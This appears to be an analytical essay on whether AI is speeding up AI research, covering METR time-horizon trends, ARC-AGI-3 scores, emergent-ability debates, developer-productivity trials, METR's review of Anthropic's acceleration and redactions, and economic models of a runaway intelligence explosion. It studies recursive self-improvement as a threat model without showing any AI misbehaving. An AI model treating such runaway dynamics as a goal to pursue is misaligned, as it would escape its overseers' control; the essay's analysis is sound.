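Todd proposed testing whether the jump was real by checking whether the model's 80% time horizon was about six hours. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart shows four hours, which is less than Todd's figure but four times the horizon of Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, a fourfold rise should take eight months, but this one took two. So the model was between zero and six months ahead of trend, depending on the measure. The smallest jump that AI Impacts counted in its study of other technologies was ten years ahead of trend.

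The cause of the jump matters more than its size. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that Anthropic built a much larger model. That would bring later progress forward, but no company can keep increasing its training compute at that rate. Todd thought the most likely explanations were this one and chance (including Anthropic catching up). He couldn't rule out that AI was learning general skills for long tasks, which would make each further doubling easier, or that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Only the speed-up in research would be the start of an intelligence explosion, and Todd judged the researchers' gains too small to account for the jump. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the company's earlier trend. This fits with Mythos Preview being unusually large, though Opus 4.7 came out too soon afterwards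 to have benefited much from it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and tests that leap

The sharpest rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, but the 62.7% is the figure to compare with the earlier scores.

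Test scores can jump like this even when the underlying ability improves steadily. This can happen when a task has many steps, one wrong step fails the whole task, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Model | Errors per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 77% | 8% |
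| 4 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.63% | 97% | 73% |

Somebody who watched only the 50-step task would see no progress and then a sudden breakthrough, while on the 5-step task the same models would seem to be slowing down. The time horizon avoids both false impressions, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish at any given success rate. If mistakes on real tasks came at a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was a fourteenth, so some short tasks must be beyond it.

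This explains part of the leap on ARC-AGI-3. If the games worked like the 50-step task, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would need an elevenfold fall in errors per step, whatever the number of steps. The comparison is loose, since the score also rewards playing efficiently. Even so, an elevenfold fall in under six months is much faster than METR's trend, which gives about a threefold fall in that time. AI did improve unusually fast at this kind of game. But developers had a well-known new target to aim at, so the leap is weak evidence of how fast AI improves at everything else. Astra's score on the ECI, which covers a much wider range of tasks, was close to trend.

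### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden leaps of this kind in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They gathered many examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. If abilities usually arrive this way, AI could acquire a dangerous one without warning.

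Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. When they gave models credit for partly correct answers to sums, the sharp rise in scores became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They could also make image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

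That explains many of the examples but perhaps not all. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even under gradual scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, because a program with one wrong line may not run, and a hacker who nearly breaks into a bank's computers steals nothing. Even if the underlying progress is smooth, the practical effects of AI could therefore arrive abruptly, with warning only for people who are already measuring the right thing.

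### Whether benchmarks match real work

Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both how much real work AI can do and how fast it is improving. His November 2026 article uses data on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give to AI. He estimates the time horizon at 80% success to be about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 times longer than his for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario, is off by a factor of more than a hundred.

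Some of this gap comes from how human time is defined. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. A constant gap would only delay when AI reaches a given time horizon. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

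OpenAI's own figures support him only in part. From March to October, OpenAI estimates, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough idea of the horizons:

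| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are unreliable because they extrapolate from long tasks to much shorter ones, though the October value happens to match Naam's. If the pattern is real, agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

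Which success rate matters depends on how easily people can spot a failure and how much harm it does. A 50% rate may be good enough when a researcher can discard a program that fails its tests and ask for another. It is less likely to be enough when a flawed experiment uses up a week of computing time, or when nobody notices that a result is subtly wrong. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable, but it makes progress look slower than a lower threshold would.

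A more general objection is that the tasks change. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. This can hide progress. For example, if agents improve from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones, but the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 70%, overall success falls from 68% to 55%. Sorting tasks by length reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because tasks of the same length differ widely. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve models.

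But researchers may also learn which jobs agents are good at and stop giving them the others, which would make progress look faster than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In OpenAI's data for the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. These figures are good evidence that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, but they can't settle whether the gap is growing. A better test would give each new model the same set of real research tasks.

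METR's November update supports Naam's explanation of the gap, that benchmarks favour work a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tests, which include tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly for choosing a research direction. AI research needs both kinds of work, so time horizons probably overstate how close AI is to doing all of it.

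### Whether the faster trend is a runaway

The speed-up of 2024 probably came from reasoning models, not from AI improving itself. Developers train these models, through trial and error with rewards, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024. In an April 2026 report, listed in its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

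A new training method can speed up progress for a few years before the boost ends. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the current speedup will end this way, because companies could increase such training very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. Its best guess, early in 2026, was that progress would slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time by 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. This is some evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't show that AI has begun to drive its own progress, because companies were also still adding computing power.

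The ECI has risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, whereas in a runaway its growth would keep accelerating. But whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Naam notes that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a steady rise of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks this problem undermines most claims about the shape of AI progress. To say that AI is accelerating, one needs a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer, and no such scale exists for AI. For example, if one converts ARC-AGI-3 scores to errors per step, progress was nearly twice as fast between July and September as between March and July. If one converts them to odds of success, the odds tripled each month in the first period and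 grew slightly more slowly in the second. Neither conversion is obviously wrong. The change in 2024 is more believable because it appears on two differently constructed scales, although both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

Sceptics can misuse smooth curves too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses a graph of AI progress from 2012 to 2025, which has no turning point, to argue against an intelligence explosion. El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in training compute and a formula that converts compute into performance, so it would have been smooth however AI had actually progressed. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew. By 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score, so this slowdown is the same illusion as the 5-step task in the table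 above. He was right that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by then, but neither the graph nor the MMLU gains could have revealed it.

All the trends here come mainly from released models, which lag behind the models that companies use for their own research. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace has otherwise not changed. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation, and they are part of the reason METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

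## What studies inside AI companies show about AI speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that build AI, which choose what to measure and publish. The best-designed studies are randomised trials, but those tested ordinary programming with older AI systems. METR's assessment of Anthropic addresses the question most directly because METR saw data on unreleased models, though it couldn't run an experiment.

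### Trials with software developers

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, so the tasks with AI were about as hard as those without it.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. The confidence interval was 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was only just distinguishable from no effect. Afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, so they underestimated how long they took with AI by a factor of about 1.5. This error matters more today than the slowdown, because much of the later evidence from AI companies consists of employees' estimates of their own speed.

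The slowdown result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

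Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them by an hour each and cuts the other three to one hour each. All ten then take 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. If the programmer holds back those three tasks, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. METR's programmers held back a minority of their tasks, which limits the bias, but METR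 still calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the gains.

The problem will get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. To run such a study, an AI company would also have to make its researchers give up AI for much of their work while its competitors kept using it. METR has suggested shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

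Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's judgement of their own work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. But their median estimates were that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down participants in METR's first trial. The survey and the trial covered different people and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about the survey.

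### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic sorts its AI research by how much of each piece of work Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a weakness, though a modest bias couldn't produce such a large rise.

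The share of work that Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. So if AI has doubled the pace of research, most of the gain must come from helping people with work they still lead.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality.

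Another of Anthropic's measures is more objective because it is based on running time. The company gives each new model the same task, to make a piece of training code run faster, and compares the new speed with the original. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have usually removed the worst inefficiencies from the code they use for expensive training runs, so a model that makes this code 52 times as fast won't make those runs 52 times cheaper. Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

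OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This definition doesn't imply that the system is reliable. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so they presumably fail at most tasks that take days unless people choose the tasks carefully.

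Anthropic published its figures for the amount of code, the training-code task and the hardest coding tasks days after it filed to sell shares to the public, and outsiders had not audited them at the time. An audit matters because an outside review found weaknesses in evidence Anthropic had used earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

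METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence about the model. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR's later assessment suggests that this has since happened.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. METR's list of the data it received, quoted by thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the volume of code and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica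 notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or the unreleased models, so it depended largely on data Anthropic supplied.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

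Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card (a technical description published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it included newer unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of the three unreleased models and when their training runs ended: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

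These models also suggest that the change was more than a single jump. One unusually large training run could explain the change if Mythos Preview had been the only model far above the old trend, but it less easily explains why several later models are on a steeper line.

The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
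| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. METR's other reasonable analyses give results from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so this wider range better reflects the overall uncertainty.

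The figure of 1.4 is the most important challenge to the doubling. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would mean that some of the later growth in its scores was not real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading and Anthropic's a better measure of progress. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up, as Todd suggested about Mythos Preview. Catching up is easier than leading because others have already shown what works, and it ends when the company reaches the front. The fairly steady rise of the public ECI since 2024 fits the first and third explanations, but the public ECI leaves out unreleased models.

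AECI also covers only some of what AI can do. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can mark, to messier ones. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, so the newest and strongest models are the hardest to place on the scale.

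METR thinks its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. These points appear in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary.

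### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Anthropic's training compute has grown, but steady growth wouldn't make progress speed up. If compute had grown fourfold in each of the last three years, for example, it would have contributed about equally to progress in all three.

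Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have increased the pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the argument that these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That isn't convincing on its own, because a breakthrough can raise the pace for more than a year. Reasoning models probably caused the general speed-up of 2024, which has lasted more than two years. METR had better evidence than the length of the acceleration, including data linking particular advances to particular employees, but the public can't examine it.

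The timing suggests that AI's contribution grew during the year. The faster trend began around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research the following February. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and its 80% figure is for October 2026. Its interviewees said that AI mainly assists researchers and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

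If AI caused 80% of the speedup, the effect of AI alone is smaller than a doubling. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is a gain of 0.9. If a fifth of that gain, 0.18, came from other causes, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times its old pace without AI, so AI made progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. Dividing the speedup proportionally instead gives 1.7. Starting from the lower estimate of 1.4, both methods give about 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to thezvi.

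This calculation may understate AI's contribution. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so Anthropic's pace might have fallen without AI. METR thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, for this reason and because progress depends heavily on more compute. Some other input had to grow very fast to overcome both obstacles, and AI labour is the obvious candidate.

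METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. This finding is the most relevant to a fast takeoff, because it leaves open the possibility that the pace will keep rising. It is also one of the least certain, because METR changed its view several times as more data arrived and isn't confident in its latest one. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR had good reasons to expect no bottleneck or just failed to find one.

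### How twelvefold productivity fits with a twofold pace

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about six times. If these estimates were accurate, one would expect the pace of progress to much more than double.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. The employees may be wrong, as the programmers in the 2025 trial were, but an error of that size, a factor of 1.5, would only reduce a gain of 12 to 8.

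A larger part of the difference may come from work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI does 80% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast, while the other 20%, such as deciding which experiments to run, takes as long as before. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 80 / 12 + 20 = 26.7 hours, so the researcher is 3.75 times as productive overall.

In Cotra's simple model, the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour without additional chips for experiments. A 3.75-fold increase in labour would therefore speed up research about 1.9 times, close to the acceleration that METR found.

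The close match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the method shows how the result depends on them:

| Share of old work that AI speeds up 12-fold | Gain for the researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Faster AI adds little if it can do only the same share of the work. If that share is 80%, going from a sixfold to a twelvefold speed-up raises the pace of research from 1.7 to 1.9 times the pace without AI, and infinitely fast AI would raise it to only 2.2 times. So under these assumptions, a huge rise in productivity reported by someone at an AI company can make research much faster only if it comes from AI doing new kinds of work, rather than the same work faster.

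People also change what they do when a tool makes some tasks faster. In the 2026 paper *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, and shows that the three can differ greatly. For example, a researcher might use AI to make ten charts in a morning that would have taken a week by hand. If one chart would have been enough, the researcher has saved only a few hours and gained nine charts of little value, but could honestly report having done a week's work in a morning.

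Another estimate of the gain, by METR researcher Kwa (2026), uses the amount of code. If Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code and each line was as good as before, several standard economic models imply that AI coding agents alone made them somewhat more than twice as productive. In one simple case, coding and the rest of the job matter equally, as labour and chips do in Cotra's model, and the gain is the square root of eight, or 2.8. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic's own caveat makes the assumption about quality doubtful.

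METR's result suggests a gain similar to Kwa's estimate. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, and pace rises with the square root of labour, then AI had the same effect as multiplying labour by 2.6 to 2.8. Both estimates depend on simplified models that may be wrong in the same way.

A true fourfold gain would have been much more surprising. Anthropic had reported such a figure for Mythos, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, it means the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely, but says that if it were true, it would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. By this standard, a twelvefold gain is even less believable, and the polls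 are better read as estimates for the tasks where people use AI most.

### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters because Anthropic has promised to have specific safeguards in place by the time AI doubles its pace of progress. These include measures to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. It also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly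 be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure this acceleration to within a few hundredths when reasonable methods give answers from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that waits until its best estimate passes two has about an even chance of already being above two when it acts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

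Some of the disagreement may come from measuring Anthropic's pace against different baselines. The company's August statement used the pace it would have had without AI, while the AECI figure uses its pace in earlier years. If other causes contributed a fifth of the acceleration, progress could be twice as fast as before even though AI alone sped it up less than twofold. Anthropic's threshold is based on the total pace and whether AI is plausibly the cause, so finding that AI alone had a less than twofold effect doesn't settle whether the company has crossed it.

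In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and later in the autumn the company gave 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Because the first figure is a minimum, the two don't show that the pace rose.

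Anthropic had conflicting incentives. Investors may welcome rapid progress, and the company was preparing to sell shares, but reporting that its pace had doubled would trigger its own safety commitments and draw attention from regulators. METR needs access to AI companies for its work, and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

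The redactions are a bigger problem than any of these because they cover most of the best evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so even readers of the full version, which is about 100 pages long, might not agree with METR.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument for hiding specific methods, but a weaker one for hiding yearly totals of algorithmic progress. Those totals would reveal much less about how Anthropic made its gains,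 and they would help outsiders test the claim that AI caused most of those gains.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace, including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

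## When AI that improves AI would run away

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't show whether the speed-up would continue by itself. Economists have worked out how fast AI's research labour must grow to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most of the remaining disagreement is about numbers that nobody has measured well.

### The runaway condition

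The usual derivation assumes that AI can already do every research task as well as people, and that the number of chips stays fixed. Software efficiency, A, is the amount of AI work those chips can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally skilled AI researcher.

The returns to research, r, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research that anyone has done so far. The condition then takes four steps:

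- To double A, researchers must multiply cumulative input by 2^(1/r).
- Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
- Each doubling of A also doubles the number of AI researchers.
- So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

That last factor is below 1 whenever r is above 1. With r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the previous one, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

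| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 372 |

With r = 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Hardly anyone believes this would literally happen, since something the model leaves out would stop it first.

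Economists usually write the same model as an equation for the speed at which A improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, L is proportional to A, so the speed of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, and r is λ/β.

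Older arguments for an explosion often left out β. Ord describes a 1985 argument by AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds and each doubling takes half as long as the last. The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which corresponds to an infinite r.

The strength of the feedback also depends on how far r is above 1. For the feedback alone to make progress ten times as fast, A has to grow by a factor of 10^(r/(r−1)). That is a hundredfold if r is 2, a thousandfold if r is 1.5 and a millionfold if r is 1.2. At 1.07 the factor would be about 10^15, so r would in practice hardly differ from 1.

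A value below 1 doesn't rule out a short burst of rapid progress, because automation could suddenly and greatly enlarge the workforce. Suppose r is 0.5, the field has done the equivalent of five years' research at its current size, and automation immediately multiplies the workforce by 100. If we ignore duplicated effort, efficiency grows elevenfold in the first year, but only 1.9-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

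### What the assumptions leave out

Full automation hasn't happened. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. Assuming a fixed number of chips isolates what software could do by itself, but in reality companies keep buying more. The assumption makes the condition stricter than it needs to be, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. That loop is already running inside AI companies, though it is slower than the software loop.

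GovAI lists four things that could weaken the software loop: diminishing returns, a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a fixed amount of time, such as long training runs. Of these, r accounts only for diminishing returns, so r above 1 is necessary for a runaway in this model but may not be enough in reality.

Data could be a separate constraint. GovAI expects the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts at tasks where a computer can check the work. AI research has many such tasks, so a data shortage would probably affect it less than a field like biology, where results come from slow and expensive experiments.

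### Estimates of r

Research has become harder in almost every field economists have studied, including agriculture, drug development and computer chips. AI research has used up easy gains too. Removing duplicated text from training data works only once, and so does correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The value of r depends on how quickly such gains run out compared with how much each one adds.

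If research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research input does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models and image recognition (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
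| Image recognition, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the last range, from Ho and Whitfill, lies entirely above it. GovAI uses their central estimates to argue that full automation could radically speed up AI progress. It calculates that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other obstacles. Part of that speed-up presumably comes from the initial jump in the workforce, since at r = 1.2, reaching that pace through feedback alone would require a millionfold gain in efficiency.

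All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research and the number of researchers grew perhaps two- or threefold a year. Applying them to a runaway means assuming that r stays the same while the workforce grows a thousandfold or more in a much shorter time. Computing power for experiments also grew quickly in those periods, so a study that counts only staff as research input credits them with what the extra computing power achieved, and probably overstates r.

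### How fast algorithms improve

Any estimate of r depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, and estimates of that growth differ greatly. The table combines figures collected by Tadepalli and by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The last column gives the value of r if research input grew 2.36-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading AI companies.

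| What the estimate covers | Gain a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running language models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All software progress, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
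| All software progress, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

So the choice of efficiency estimate alone can move r from far below the threshold to far above it. Each estimate is also imprecise. The one for training language models is based on 231 models, and its confidence interval runs from efficiency doubling every 4.5 months to doubling every 14.3 months.

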